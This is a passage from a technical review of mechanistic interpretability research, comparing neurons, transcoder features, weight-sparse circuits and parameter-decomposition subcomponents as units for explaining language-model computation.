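Some features combine several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond. One is also active on "transparent", another on colours in general, and the third on words that sound like "red", such as "ted". A transcoder had features active only on "red". The decoder of one had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions, compared with 0.73 for the closest neuron alone. A feature like this is a larger unit than a neuron, but its output still lies along a single direction, so it isn't evidence for higher-rank transformations.

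The largest gap concerns features that recur without matching a neuron. In the experiment with repeated training, the transcoders kept a fixed number of active features. When the researchers instead used JumpReLU transcoders, which give every feature its own threshold, about 67,000 features recurred but only 13,000 matched neurons, so more than 50,000 recurring features match no neuron. Most of the 13 public transcoders are JumpReLU transcoders. These unmatched features weaken the claim that only neuron features are stable, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. They could reflect groups of neurons that work together, or regularities in the text, such as common word pairs, that two transcoders would learn independently.

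### Circuits built from neurons

Single neurons can still be useful units for tracing a computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to find the neurons that influence a model's answer. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's subject-verb agreement. They conclude that neurons describe the computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, with 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs built from some transcoders captured more of the model's computation than graphs built from neurons.

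In another task, the model had to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and changed the model's output by altering their activations. The neurons in such a set may work together for all states, or each state may have its own few neurons. As with addition, researchers could test this by removing neurons one at a time and recording which cities the model gets wrong.

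### Tests on layers with known units

When a transcoder matches a neuron, researchers usually can't check whether the neuron is the right unit. *Sparse Transformer* avoids this problem by training a small, five-layer language model, whose units are known, on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the output. A language model's descriptions of these neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicts text equally well.

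The transcoder in this test had ideal conditions because it matched the layer, with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. Its output error was only 1%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest decoder direction was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. The best of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24, so the transcoder recovered much of the structure, but it reproduced the layer's output far better than it identified the layer's units. Transcoders are therefore likely to miss some neurons in ordinary models, even when the neurons are the correct units.

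*Sparse Transformer* also describes the reverse experiment, in which a dense layer was trained to copy the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. A layer can reproduce the behaviour of many separate units without having a neuron for any of them. In an ordinary model, a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs could be such a mixture.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained gated MLPs to copy a layer of Gemma 3 4B. A student the same size as the original layer left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and matched 73% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.7. A student with an eighth of the neurons left 15% unexplained but matched only 0.9%. Small students apparently reproduce the layer by combining neurons in new ways. This limits what we could learn about the original neurons from a small mixture of gated matrices, even if it copied the layer well.

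### Combinations of features in the signs of the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for units that span several neurons by reading the weights directly. They trained small networks to compute logical formulas, such as "(x3 and x6) or (x2 and x4)". A ReLU neuron can compute "x3 and x6" as

relu(x3 + x6 − 1),

which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. In the scheme that Adler and colleagues propose, the network repeats this calculation on several neurons, which together form the feature's code. If the code for "x3 and x6" consists of neurons 4 and 10, both inputs have positive weights to those two neurons.

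Codes allow features to share neurons. Suppose "x2 and x4" uses neurons 4 and 7. If only x2 and x3 are on, neuron 4 receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and switches on, although neither pair that uses it is complete. Neurons 7 and 10 stay off, so the next layer can avoid this error by requiring both neurons of a code to be on. Such errors happen together more often when codes overlap more.

Adler and colleagues recorded only whether each weight was positive, negative or close to zero. The codes appeared much more often than chance would predict. For formulas without negation, they could read the whole computation from the weights. Accuracy fell once a formula had too many terms for the network to hold all the necessary codes.

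These networks combine separate features in a clear sense. They apply the same operation, "and", to every pair, but each pair has its own code, so changing one pair's code would leave most of the others intact. Matching features to single neurons would miss this structure, because each feature uses several neurons that also serve other features. However, the tasks gave the networks little to share between pairs, since knowing that x3 goes with x6 doesn't help predict that x2 goes with x4. In translation, learning to translate one animal word may help with another.

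### Networks trained to have few connections

Researchers can make a network's weights easier to read by limiting how many it may use. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, the researchers then removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its error on the task below a fixed level. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models that predict code equally well.

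One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The same channel carries the signal for both kinds of mark, with opposite signs, so the model has no separate rule for each. This is about the smallest shared operation possible, since it covers only two kinds of input.

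Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two nested ones. It gives each opening bracket a positive value and averages this value over the preceding text, so a higher average indicates deeper nesting. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that the model would fail on long lists, because more tokens dilute the average. A list of memorised cases would not have suggested this error. The model did fail on longer lists, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

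Training with few weights favours shared operations, such as the gated matrix in the translation example, which needs far fewer numbers than the word list. The sharing in these circuits may therefore result partly from the training method. Dense models make the same error on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar average, but it doesn't show that they compute it with equally few parts.

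Gao and colleagues consider sparse models too inefficient to match the performance of leading models, and they had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with maps that translate activations between the two at every layer. These results are preliminary, and the sparse model is again a replacement that may compute differently from the original.

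### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is a method for finding larger units in an existing network. It aims to write the network's weights as a sum of components, so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component is a complete set of weights for the network, most of which may be zero, and the components add up to the original weights. For every input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It keeps the components that contribute most and adjusts them until they can reproduce the output without the others. The method penalizes rank, but a component can still have a rank above one, so a single component could represent a shared transformation.

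The method is expensive because each component is as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, and leaves it to a later step to group those that tend to be active together. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a complete language model. Their method has five parts:

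1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder, W = U_1V_1ᵀ + U_2V_2ᵀ + … + Δ.
2. Train a second network to predict how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may vanish completely, partly or not at all. The remainder always counts as unimportant.
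4. Require the model's predictions to stay close to the original ones, both for random multipliers and for multipliers that a search has chosen to do as much damage as possible.
5. Penalise the total importance, with an extra penalty on subcomponents that are important often, and keep the remainder small.

Subcomponents can outnumber the rows and columns of a matrix, which lets the method separate features in superposition. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a rank-one matrix and so fit in a single subcomponent, for example if one uses positive readings and the other negative ones. The basic penalty gives no reason to separate them, which is why the method also penalizes frequent use.

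### Why a word list fails the ablation test

The requirement in the third and fourth parts can distinguish a matrix from a list. Suppose part of a layer copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged, and the inputs are three unit vectors 120 degrees apart. For each input v_i, a list could have an entry that computes v_i v_iᵀx. For the input v_1, the first entry alone gives the correct output, v_1, so the other two entries might be marked as unimportant.

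The other two entries still respond, however, each with a reading of −1/2. Together they write −(v_2 + v_3)/2, which equals v_1/2, so with all three switched on, the output is 1.5 times what it should be. The list therefore fails when the test leaves the unimportant entries on. Two perpendicular rank-one matrices pass the test, because they add up to the original weights and a reading of zero produces no output. Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why their method should not split one mechanism into many special cases.

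In their experiments, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available varied eightfold. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of their dictionary. This supports the argument because it makes it less likely that the subcomponents are an arbitrary set that would grow if more were available.

### What the method found in a language model

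The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues divided its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors, into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 subcomponents per token. In one test, a language model had to spot the one text that did not activate a given unit. When the researchers ignored very small importance values, the subcomponents did about as well on this test as ordinary transcoder features.

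The copy is imperfect. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all subcomponents on and only the remainder missing, but it rose to 2.94 with just the important subcomponents, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The copy also withstood only a limited search for damaging multipliers. The KL divergence, which measures how far its predictions differ from the original ones, was 0.8 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable, but they don't claim to know how much resistance is enough.

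They also compared the method with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. At equal sparsity, measured in either active units or active parameters, the subcomponents increased the loss less than the transcoders did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and evaluated both methods on the same range of objectives. The stronger argument for the subcomponents is that they add up to the model's own weights.

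Some subcomponents operate on almost every input. In the second attention layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix was important for 96.7% of tokens, and one subcomponent of the key matrix for 99.8%. These two matrices determine which earlier tokens an attention head uses. Together, the two subcomponents direct attention towards recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing most other query subcomponents had little effect. The model therefore applies one mechanism across nearly all its inputs, although each subcomponent has rank one. Other subcomponents in the same layer are much narrower, such as one for the word "it".

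### Whether any component has a rank above one

Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including multidimensional ones and ones spread over several neurons. An earlier version of the method also found induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a transformer trained on a simple task. These results show that researchers can use the approach to find larger units when they know what to look for.

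Every subcomponent in the language model has a rank of one because the method requires it. The researchers developed a way to group subcomponents into larger components but rarely used it, since the individual subcomponents were usually interpretable without it. However, a subcomponent can make sense by itself and still be part of a larger unit. In the translation example, the method could split a rank-ten matrix into ten subcomponents that each have a plausible meaning, such as size or habitat, even if the network always needs all ten together.

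The extra penalty on frequent use may also hide broad units, because it favors splitting them into pieces that the network needs less often. The method also treats the two matrices of an MLP layer separately, so even a single gated transformation would consist of pieces from both. Testing for shared transformations therefore requires grouping the pieces. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an informal experiment by Mayner, compared ways of doing this. Grouping pieces by how often they are important together recovered the known mechanisms of a small network better than a measure based on output gradients, which Mayner had expected to work best.

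Subcomponents that are important together may still be separate features, because separate features often occur in the same texts. To show that a group applies one transformation, researchers would still have to edit its combined matrix and check that the outputs change accordingly for all its inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues have taken a first step by editing subcomponents by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say they consider the approach more or less ready for larger models. If so, they could apply this test to the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, whose periods already suggest what the combined matrix should do.
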